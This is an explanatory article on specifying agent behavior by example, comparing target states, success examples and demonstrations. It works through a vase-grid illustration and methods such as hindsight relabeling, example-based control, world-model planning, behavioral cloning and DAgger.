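# Specifying behavior by example: target world states compared with demonstrated actions

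## What can be matched when behavior is specified by example?

Specification by example means telling a machine what to do with examples instead of rules or a formula for success. The two basic forms are showing how the world should look when the job is done, for instance with a photograph of an open door, and showing someone doing the job step by step. One recording can often serve as either, since a video of someone opening a door ends with an image of an open door.

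Both forms are appealing because, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, human experts know how to demonstrate a task even when they do not know how to program it. But Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that some tasks require the exact path, while others allow a different path to a similar end result. A recording does not show which kind of task it belongs to, so any comparison of the two forms has to begin with what the learner must match.

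### The vase grid and the basic terms

Suppose, for example, that a robot on a three-by-three grid of floor squares has to get from the bottom middle square to the top middle one. A vase stands on the center square, and the robot breaks it by driving onto that square. The robot can move one square up, down, left or right, and it stays at the goal once it gets there. The shortest route (up, up) takes two steps and breaks the vase. A person who cares about the vase demonstrates a four-step detour (left, up, up, right) that spares it.

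A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. In the grid, it consists of the robot's square and the condition of the vase. An observation, such as a camera image, may show only part of the state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A *demonstration* is a trajectory from someone who does the task acceptably.

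The standard model behind all this is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), as in most of the literature, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is then a product:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{\infty} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $T$ is the probability that an action taken in one state leads to a given next state. The learner controls only $\pi$, while a slippery floor or a weak motor changes $T$. A requirement about actions therefore constrains only the policy, but a requirement about states constrains the combined result of $\pi$ and $T$. A robot on a different floor may need different actions to meet the same requirement about states.

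A *reward* is a number that the agent receives for a state, or for an action in a state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The total usually gives later rewards less weight. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), for example, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. This keeps the total finite however long the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal contributes 0.81 to the total by the short route and about 0.66 by the detour. Discounting therefore favors the faster route, even if the person who set the goal doesn't care about speed.

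The remaining term is the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

$P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the chance that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ when it follows $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. A more intuitive reading, which *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses, is that if a run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, the occupancy of a state is the chance that the run stops there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the demonstrated detour gives the starting square a share of 0.10, the three squares of the left column 0.09, 0.081 and about 0.073, and the goal, where the robot remains, about 0.656. The short route gives the start 0.10, the vase's square 0.09 and the goal 0.81.

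Multiplying a state's share by $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the share for each state-action pair. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses this version without the factor $1-\gamma$, which changes only the scale. It relies on an earlier theorem by Syed and colleagues that, for a given start and dynamics, only one policy produces a given state-action occupancy. Matching that occupancy therefore amounts to matching the policy, at least in the states it visits. The theorem does not cover occupancy over states alone, which can be the same for policies that choose different actions.

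### From a target state to a fixed list of actions

A person with an example can ask the learner to match any of six things. The table lists them from loosest to tightest, and its last column assumes that every move works as intended.

| What the learner must match | In the vase grid | Does the short route pass? |
|---|---|---|
| One target state | The robot is on the top middle square | Yes |
| A set of success examples | Several pictures of the robot on that square | Yes, unless the vase also counts |
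| A distribution over states | About 24% of discounted time in the left column, none in the center | No |
| An ordered sequence of states | Bottom middle, bottom left, middle left, top left, top middle | No |
| A policy's action in each state | Left from the start, up from bottom left and middle left, right from top left | No |
| A fixed sequence of actions | Left, up, up, right, whatever happens | No |

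In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a target state as input alongside the current state, and the agent learns by practice to reach the target. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, a section of their 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, describe a goal of achievement as getting to a particular state as quickly as possible. Under that definition, the short route through the vase is both permitted and the best one in the grid. The target here covers only the robot's position, so strictly it is a set of two complete states, one with the vase whole and one with it broken. A target that also required the vase to be whole would rule out the short route and the side effect of breaking the vase.

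Success examples are useful when no single picture captures the job. A door, for instance, can be open at many angles and in many kinds of light. *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford CS 224R, describes collecting successful and unsuccessful states, training a classifier to tell them apart, and using its output as the reward. A set of states allows more endings than a single state, but it is second in the table because several examples together carry more information about which features matter. If the vase is whole in every successful picture, the classifier may or may not learn to use that feature.

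When the target is a distribution over states, the route begins to matter. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that learn from an expert's states without its actions. What these methods match depends partly on the expert. If the learner has the same dynamics as the expert, it can try to follow the expert's transitions from state to state. A robot with a low speed limit cannot follow a faster robot's transitions, and a robot with a failing battery or a heavier load cannot follow those of an otherwise identical robot without these problems. Methods for such cases match the distribution of states instead.

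How much information a distribution over states leaves out depends on the data. For a single run that never revisits a square, a discounted distribution reveals the order of the squares, because earlier squares get more weight. When several different runs are pooled, the order can no longer be inferred from each square's share. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) takes an intermediate approach, matching the distribution over pairs of consecutive states. Two policies can still agree on every such pair and choose different actions.

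Imitation in the narrow sense requires examples that include actions. Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrated action from each state. Ho and Ermon's method compares the learner's whole state-action occupancy with the expert's, so the learner must act and observe the results.

Inverse reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it starts from demonstrations, as cloning does, but infers a reward function that would explain them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way. A recovered reward resembles a target more than a list of actions, and an agent can pursue it by a route that nobody demonstrated. Yet Ho and Ermon proved that if the method may use any cost function (a reward with the sign reversed), with no penalty for complexity, then reinforcement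 learning on the recovered cost reproduces the expert's state-action occupancy exactly. In the demonstration environment, the result is then equivalent to matching the expert's policy. Unlike a copied policy, however, the reward can be used to train an agent again in a new environment.

A demonstration can be reduced to any of the looser specifications. Removing the actions leaves a sequence of states, removing the order as well leaves a distribution of states, and keeping only the final state leaves an example of success. In a robot experiment by Sharma and colleagues, included in the Stanford CS 224R slides, the researchers collected 50 demonstrations and used the final states as examples of success. So the way a person collected an example does not determine what the learner will match. The conversion does not work in reverse, because a picture of the robot on the top middle square does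 not show the detour.

### Replaying actions and reacting to states

The last two rows of the table both produce left, up, up, right when every move succeeds, but they differ when a move fails. Suppose the wheels slip on the first move and the robot stays on the bottom middle square. A robot that replays the recorded actions then moves up onto the center square and breaks the vase. The third action takes it to the goal. It has driven the short route, even though it issued the demonstrated actions in order.

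A robot with a cloned policy is still on the square where the demonstrator went left, so it tries left again and reaches the goal in five moves with the vase intact. In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling warns of the same problem with macro-operators, which are packaged sequences of actions. Where outcomes are uncertain, an agent cannot execute them "ballistically", meaning without adjusting its actions along the way.

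So a tighter specification demands more of the robot's behavior but doesn't guarantee a better result. A fixed sequence of actions leaves the robot no choice, so the outcome depends on the floor. Cloning avoids this problem only where it has data. The demonstration gives an action for four squares, and on the right-hand side of the grid the robot's behavior depends on how the fitted policy extends to states outside the demonstration.

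### Where the methods came from

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes an early reacting policy, a small neural network that turned a coarse camera image and a laser range reading into one of 45 steering directions. It drove a converted van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a meter per second. Osa and colleagues count ALVINN among the earliest successes of imitation learning, but the 1988 network was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with a calculated correct curve, rather than on a human's driving. Pomerleau planned to have it learn from a human driver, and later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that it did so in under five minutes by watching one drive.

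Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, specified behavior by target states and gave an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is working. What the agent learned about reaching one goal helped it reach others. In a synthetic domain with uncertain outcomes, the algorithm did better than Q-learning, a standard method that does not use the structure goals share. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal and derived three algorithms for extracting one. Osa and colleagues trace a related problem in control theory to work by Kalman in 1964.

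### Emulation and imitation in psychology

Since the late 1980s, animal behavior researchers have drawn a similar distinction between *emulation*, in which the observer tries to reproduce the result it saw by any means, and *imitation*, in which it also copies the actions. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four with a puzzle box. A demonstrator first pushed a tool into a hole in the top of the box, where it only struck a barrier, and then used the tool through a door in the front to fetch a reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so the observer could see that the action at the top was useless. Among chimpanzees that met the opaque box first, the median share of tool insertions that went into the useless hole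 fell from 59% to 6% when they moved to the clear box. Among children who met the boxes in that order, it went from 71% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The children kept copying even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and had left the room.

The groups were small, and the contrast between the species is less clear than it looks from these figures. Chimpanzees sometimes copy a method too. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* covers work in which they switched on a light in the experimenter's odd way, but only if the experimenter's hands had been free. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, argue that differences in procedure between studies make it hard to draw broad conclusions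 about why children copy useless actions.

In the grid, a learner that judges by the goal square alone would treat the detour around the vase as two wasted steps, no different from putting the tool in the top hole of the puzzle box. An emulator would drop the detour unless it already had some reason to value the vase. An imitator would keep it either way, and would keep the useless actions too.

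## How does an agent learn from examples of target states?

An agent in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, like an emulator, has to work out for itself how to reach the result. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes the goal $g$ as an input, so a single policy can steer a robot to many targets, and the user changes the task by changing $g$.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, a benchmark for agents of this kind, define the task as learning to reach any state from any other in the fewest steps. For every goal $g$, the policy should maximize

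$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\delta_g(s_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run, and $\delta_g(s_t)$ is 1 if the state at step $t$ is the goal and 0 otherwise. For a long run, this is the goal's occupancy divided by $1-\gamma$. On the vase grid, the occupancy is 0.81 by the short route and 0.656 by the detour.

### A reward only on arrival

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a test that each state passes or fails. The agent receives −1 at each step where the state fails and 0 where it passes. The test can cover the whole state or only part of it. In the paper's robot tasks, it checks only whether an object is within a set distance of a target position.

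A reward like this is *sparse*. It is easy to write because it doesn't specify how to do the task, but it makes learning slow. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every action earns the same −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of $n$ bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a randomly chosen pattern. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so trial and error will almost never reach the goal. A standard deep reinforcement learning method solved the task only up to 13 bits.

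Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the target state works on the bit-flipping task, but every distance-based reward the researchers tried on the robot tasks failed. They suggest this was because the reward didn't match the test for success, and because the agent lost reward whenever it pushed the box the wrong way, which discouraged it from experimenting. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all.

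### Turning a failure into a success at something else

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight relabeling*, which keeps the sparse reward but changes the goal after the fact. After each attempt, the agent stores the run with its original goal and again with a goal that the run did reach, recalculating the reward for each step under the new goal. Similarly, a hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a net further to the right. Relabeling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks, but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

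Suppose the robot on the vase grid is aiming for the top middle square, and each attempt lasts three moves. Early in training it goes up, right, then up, and ends on the top right square.

| Move | Result | Reward for the original goal (top middle) | Reward after relabeling (top right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Center square, vase breaks | −1 | −1 |
| Right | Middle right square | −1 | −1 |
| Up | Top right square | −1 | 0 |

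The agent uses these rewards to estimate $Q(s,a,g)$, the discounted total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and if every step after arrival earns 0, the relabeled run gives the last move a value of 0, the second −1 and the first −1.9. These values give the agent some information about how to reach the top right square. The values of all three moves for the original goal fall toward −10, the total for never arriving.

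The simplest version treats the final state of a run as its goal. A better version also gives each step extra goals, taken from states reached after that step in the same run, so the first move in the table also counts as a success at reaching the center. In the experiments, four or eight extra goals per stored step worked best.

The robot broke the vase on this run, and whether that matters depends on how goals are defined. Relabeling requires a rule that converts any state into a goal that the state satisfies. If the rule returns only the robot's square, the run counts as a success at reaching the top right, the same as going right and then up twice to avoid the vase. If the rule also returns the vase's condition, the run counts as a success at reaching "top right, vase broken", but not "top right, vase whole".

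Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The same algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none of them without it. It also learned faster when it practiced on many goals, even if only one of them mattered. The researchers moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the observed positions, it succeeded in all five.

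Relabeling makes every run informative about some goal, though perhaps not the one the user asked for. If the robot never leaves the bottom row, it becomes good at reaching squares in the bottom row. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* that an agent aiming straight for a distant goal often fails because its current policy can't yet get there. Their method, Cago, takes intermediate goals from demonstrations. It counts how often the agent has visited each demonstrated state, finds the furthest one the agent reaches regularly, and picks the next practice goal from near it. Cago uses the demonstrations mainly as a source of practice goals, but it also trains a policy to imitate them and uses that policy to explore beyond each goal.

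### Estimating which states come later

Contrastive reinforcement learning does without the reward for arrival. The agent learns to tell which states tend to follow a given state and action. It takes a state and action from a run together with a state that came later in that run, and compares this pair with pairs whose second state comes from elsewhere in the data. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, give the quantity that the resulting score estimates:

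$$f(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \text{ is reached later} \mid s,a)}{p(g \text{ is reached later})}$$

Both probabilities are discounted, so the numerator is the occupancy measure, now starting from a particular state and action. The denominator is how common the goal is as a later state overall. It is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action looks best for a given goal.

Suppose the top middle square makes up 10% of the later states in the robot's data, and that going up from the start leads to the short route while going left leads to the detour. The ratio is 0.81 divided by 0.10, or 8.1, for going up and about 6.6 for going left, so the agent goes up and breaks the vase.

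Park and colleagues compared contrastive learning with five other methods on OGBench. All six learned only from a fixed set of recorded runs. In the maze tasks below, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a given place. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm rearranges cubes or presses buttons that change the colors of neighboring buttons.

| OGBench task | Contrastive success rate | Best of the other five |
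|---|---|---|
| Large maze, long recorded runs | 83% | 91% |
| Large maze, long recorded runs, camera images only | 84% | 53% |
| Large maze, short recorded runs | 11% | 67% |
| One cube | 19% | 68% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 0% |
| Nine-button puzzle | 3% | 95% |

The method works well in mazes, even from images, when the recordings contain long journeys. When each recording covers only a few maze cells, the agent has to combine several of them, and it mostly fails. This is probably because the contrastive score is learned from states that occurred in the same recording, so training provides little information about distant places that never appear in one recording together.

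By September 2026, other methods were well ahead of contrastive learning on long tasks. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) report average success rates on five of OGBench's hardest long tasks of 17% for contrastive learning, 55% for the best earlier method, and 64% for their own method, DCRL. Contrastive learning's results varied widely between tasks. It reached 62% in a giant maze with a humanoid robot, though with large differences between training runs, and at most 1% on two large button puzzles, where DCRL scored 100% and 87%. With eight cubes, no method got above 15%.

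DCRL treats the value of a route as the product of the values of its parts. If a goal four steps away has a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, each two-step half has a value of 0.81, and $0.81 \times 0.81$ gives the same result. The method splits each recorded run in half repeatedly and learns the shortest pieces first, then the longer ones. When Jeon and Lee reversed that order in the humanoid maze, the success rate fell from 93% to 18%. A second training objective joins pieces from different runs to find shorter routes. The product rule holds only if an action taken in a given state always has the same result, which would not be true on a slippery floor.

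These results all concern fixed recordings, but an agent that practices can also collect the data it lacks. Wantlin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Liu and colleagues in which simply learning to reach goals led to strong exploration, even with very sparse rewards. Earlier contrastive agents had access during training to the goals they would be tested on. Wantlin and colleagues instead have the agent choose its own practice goals, favoring states it has rarely visited.

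### Success examples in place of a reward

In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) study *example-based control*, in which the user supplies examples of success instead of a reward. The agent should maximize the probability that the task is solved at a future time, with later times given less weight. With only one success example, the problem reduces to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

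Earlier methods, such as VICE, use a success classifier as the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues do without that reward. Their classifier $C(s,a)$ looks at a state and an action and estimates whether success will come *later*. They set it up so that its odds equal the probability of future success:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p(\text{success later} \mid s,a)$$

The difficulty is getting training labels, since nobody has marked which ordinary states lead to success. The method, called recursive classification of examples, gets them from the classifier's own output one step later. It repeats the following steps:

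1. Take some success examples, pair each with an action from the current policy, and train the classifier to output 1 on them, with weight $1-\gamma$.
2. Take ordinary steps from practice. For each one, compute the odds $w = C/(1-C)$ at the *next* state and action.
3. Train the classifier to output $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$ at the earlier state and action, with weight $1+\gamma w$.
4. Adjust the policy toward actions that the classifier rates highly, and practice some more.

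Suppose the classifier outputs 1/3 for the state just after the robot grips a door handle. The odds are then 0.5, which means a 50% chance of future success. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the training label for the step before is $0.45/1.45$, or about 0.31, which gives odds of 0.45, 10% lower than one step later. Repeating this over many steps carries information about success from the examples back to states that look nothing like them. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, with a finite table of states and actions, these updates are on average the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward proportional to the probability that a state is a success, though the agent never has to know that reward. They also proved that the process converges.

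The experiments covered seven simulated manipulation tasks, including opening a drawer, picking an object from a bin and hammering a nail. Each task came with 200 success examples. The new method did best on all seven, and no other method made any progress on bin picking or hammering. The strongest of the others, an imitation method called SQIL that gives a reward of 1 for example states and 0 for all others, made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

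Several of the rival methods were designed to learn from demonstrations but received only the same 200 final states as the new method in this experiment, so the results don't show that success examples work better than demonstrations. The new method failed when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it full expert trajectories, which makes sense because it would then treat every state along the way, even the first, as an example of the completed task.

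In a further test, the robot used camera images to reach objects whose size changed between attempts. It could not reproduce any of the example images exactly, because the object was a different size. It still reached the objects, so it had learned something more general than the specific images. Both the new method and the competing methods struggled with image versions of the harder tasks.

### What success examples leave open

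Eysenbach and colleagues also identify an ambiguity that affects every method of this kind. Success examples show what successful states look like. They do not show how likely a given state is to be a success, because that depends on how often the user was in that state without succeeding. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid \text{success})}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(\text{success})$$

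where $p_U$ refers to the states that the user visited. The success examples provide the numerator of the fraction. Nothing the user has supplied provides the denominator.

In their illustration, a person collecting success examples for a tidying task usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that 80% of the examples show an object on that shelf, 20% show one on a low shelf, and 10% of all the states the person visited were successes.

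| | Eye-level shelf | Low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Share of success examples | 80% | 20% |
| First user: share of all states visited | 8% | 2% |
| First user: chance that the state is a success | 100% | 100% |
| Second user: share of all states visited | 8% | 20% |
| Second user: chance that the state is a success | 100% | 10% |

The first user was happy with either shelf and used the low one less. The second often put things on the low shelf, but that was the right place only one time in ten. Their success examples are identical, so a robot that sees only those cannot tell which user it is working for.

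The usual solution is to assume that the user visited states as often as they appear in the robot's own data. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier work made this assumption without stating it. But a robot built close to the floor might be at the low shelf in 20% of its data and at the eye-level shelf in 8%. It would conclude that the low shelf is right only 10% of the time, even if it is working for the first user, and would needlessly struggle to reach the high shelf.

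Their alternative is to plan for the worst case, choosing the policy that does best when the unknown frequencies are as unfavorable as possible. They proved that this amounts to making the agent's distribution over states match the distribution of success examples as closely as it can. (The mismatch is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, $\int (\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$, which is zero when two distributions are identical.) In the tidying task, the ideal would be to spend 80% of discounted time with objects on the eye-level shelf and 20% with them on the low one. This protects the user if some examples are wrong, but it changes the instruction from reaching any acceptable state to matching a distribution. The proportions in the user's photographs now matter, even if they only reflect which shelf was easier to photograph.

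### Planning toward a picture

The methods so far use practice or recordings to learn which actions lead to a goal. An agent with a *world model*, a learned predictor of what its actions will do, can also work this out when it acts. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an image encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, without action data. They then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, which included both successful and failed attempts without labels distinguishing them.

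The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into arrays of numbers, $z_k$ and $z_g$. The robot then looks for the actions that minimize

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predicted encoding after the actions $a_1$ to $a_T$, and $s_k$ is the position of the arm and gripper. The search starts with random candidate actions, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal image, samples new candidates near them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan, takes a new image and plans again. In one setup, with 800 candidates per round and ten rounds, each action took 16 seconds to choose.

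Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two labs that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, while a policy trained by behavior cloning and given image goals did so in 15% for the cup and 10% for the box.

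The robot did better at moving the cup than at grasping it, but for pick-and-place it received three images in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It spent a fixed number of steps on each. A planner that looks only a short way ahead needs these intermediate images because the arm must first move toward the object, which can make the scene look less like the final picture. In the terms of the earlier table, the user supplied a short sequence of states instead of a single target.

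*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., October 2026), a successor to V-JEPA 2, uses a single final image without the intermediate ones. Its predictors have up to 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for V-JEPA 2's, and were trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked and placed one in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is well below V-JEPA 2's, but the task was harder because the robot had to find the intermediate steps itself.

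One simulated task shows a weakness of using images as targets. The robot had to push an object to a new place and return its arm to where it started, so the start and goal images differed only in the object's position. No model succeeded with less than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, roughly a hundred times what simple reaching required. A planner that minimizes the difference between images does well only if the image encoding gives enough weight to the difference the user cares about.

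The choice of encoding can make a large difference. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene by its objects, reports a success rate of 86.1% on robot arm tasks with visual goals, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of the earlier model. A better predictor on top of V-JEPA 2.1's encoding raised its rate to 58.3%, so faulty prediction was only part of the problem. In *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, a proposal without experiments, Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026) caution that the distance between encodings may not shrink steadily as the robot makes progress, and that many different pictures can show the same finished task.

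### What the user has to supply

| Method | From the user | From practice or recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight relabeling | A target, a test for reaching it, and a rule for which features of a state count as a goal | The agent's own attempts |
| Contrastive learning | A target state | Recorded runs or the agent's own attempts |
| Example-based control | A set of success examples | The agent's own attempts, to learn what its actions do |
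| Planning with a world model | A goal image, and sometimes intermediate images | Robot recordings with known actions |

None of these methods needs an example of the right action, so the user can produce the target state by means that the robot does not have. Eysenbach and colleagues mention that a person could use two arms to set up a scene for a one-armed robot, or find pictures of success on the internet. Zholus and colleagues made their goal images partly by placing the object in the grasping position by hand. The person has to recognize the finished job, and the agent learns how to reach it from experience of what its actions do.

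In practice, specifying a task by target states often still requires some knowledge of how to do it. Whoever supplied the three images for V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place task knew that the object has to be in the gripper before it can move. In the hindsight relabeling experiments, the robot initially learned the lifting task only when half of the practice runs began from a recorded state in which the arm already held the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they didn't need this starting state if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Varying the target also required no demonstration, but someone had to understand why the robot was stuck.

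## How does an agent learn by copying demonstrations?

A demonstration contains the actions, so an agent that copies it doesn't have to work out how to reach the result. But copying can go wrong in situations the demonstration doesn't cover. Suppose the robot on the vase grid starts on the bottom right square, one to the right of where the demonstrator started. If it replays left, up, up, right, the first move takes it to the bottom middle square, the second breaks the vase and the third reaches the goal. The fourth would take it one square past the goal, but the grid keeps the robot at the goal once it arrives.

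A robot with a cloned policy has no demonstrated action to follow on the bottom right square. If it goes left, it joins the demonstrated route at its start and leaves the vase intact. If it goes up, it reaches the middle right square, which the demonstration doesn't cover either, and going left from there breaks the vase.

### Cloning as prediction

Behavioral cloning treats each demonstrated step as a separate prediction problem. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the usual version chooses the policy that minimizes

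$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

where $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$. A policy that gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total for that step, and one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.3. For policies that output a single action, such as a steering angle, Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, give a second version, which adds up a loss between the policy's action and the demonstrated one. The squared difference is a common choice.

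Neither version contains a reward, a target state or any information about what the actions do, and the agent doesn't practice. This simplicity is one reason the method is widely used. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) describes cloning as the core of recent foundation models for the physical world, which learn many tasks from very large collections of demonstrations.

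### Why small errors grow

A driver's mistakes affect what it sees next, whereas a wrong prediction in ordinary supervised learning has no effect on the next example. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy trained to copy a person playing a racing game. The policy drove off the road even though it predicted the person's steering about as well on held-out data as on the training data, which rules out overfitting. A small steering error takes the car away from the middle of the road, where the screen looks unlike most of the training images, so the next error is more likely and often larger.

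Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, measured in states from the expert's own runs, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

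Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert would also have reached, so $\varepsilon$ applies. The chance of a mistake during the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, or $T\varepsilon$. After the first mistake, the training error gives no information about what the learner will do, and in the worst case it makes a mistake at every remaining step. At most $T$ steps remain, so the expected number of mistakes is at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be only $T\varepsilon$.

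Some tasks really do produce this kind of growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. The task might be to alternate between left and right. During training the learner always sees the correct previous item, and it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. When it runs on its own, it sees its own last output instead, so one slip puts it out of step until it slips again. The expected number of mistakes is

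$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With an error rate of 1% in training, this gives:

| Length of the run | Mistakes if errors did not spread ($T\varepsilon$) | Expected mistakes | Upper bound ($T^2\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 20 steps | 0.2 | 1.86 | 4 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the number of mistakes by 3.6, close to the factor of 4 it would be if mistakes grew with the square of the number of steps. The number grows more slowly in longer runs, because a learner that keeps slipping in and out of sync is wrong about half the time.

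### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for each step of the task, using states that the earlier policies had actually reached. This isn't practical for a long task such as driving. Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which trains one policy in rounds:

1. Record the expert doing the task and clone a policy from the recording.
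2. Let the policy run, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would be right in each of those states. The learner does not carry out these actions during the run.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train the policy again, and go back to step 2.

If an early policy on the vase grid strays onto the bottom right square, the expert supplies the missing action for that square. The data then cover the states the learner reaches, including those the expert would never reach.

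With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the task's length, $T$. When recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, so the extra cost can again grow with the square of $T$.

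The vase grid can be either kind of task. If only delay is penalized, a wrong turn to the bottom right adds two steps. If every step with a broken vase carries a penalty of 1, driving onto the center square adds that penalty to every remaining step of the run, and no later correction helps.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The policy steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image of the screen. Policies cloned only from a person's laps kept falling off no matter how much data they had, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. Bagnell puts the rate at three to four falls per lap. With DAgger, which collected about one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

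In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings had no example of getting free. DAgger's policies eventually learned to get free because they got stuck during training and the expert showed them what to do.

The same method later taught a small aircraft to fly between trees about as well as a human pilot. According to Bagnell, many of its crashes happened when the aircraft dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The expert's answers couldn't fix this because the policy acted only on what the camera currently showed.

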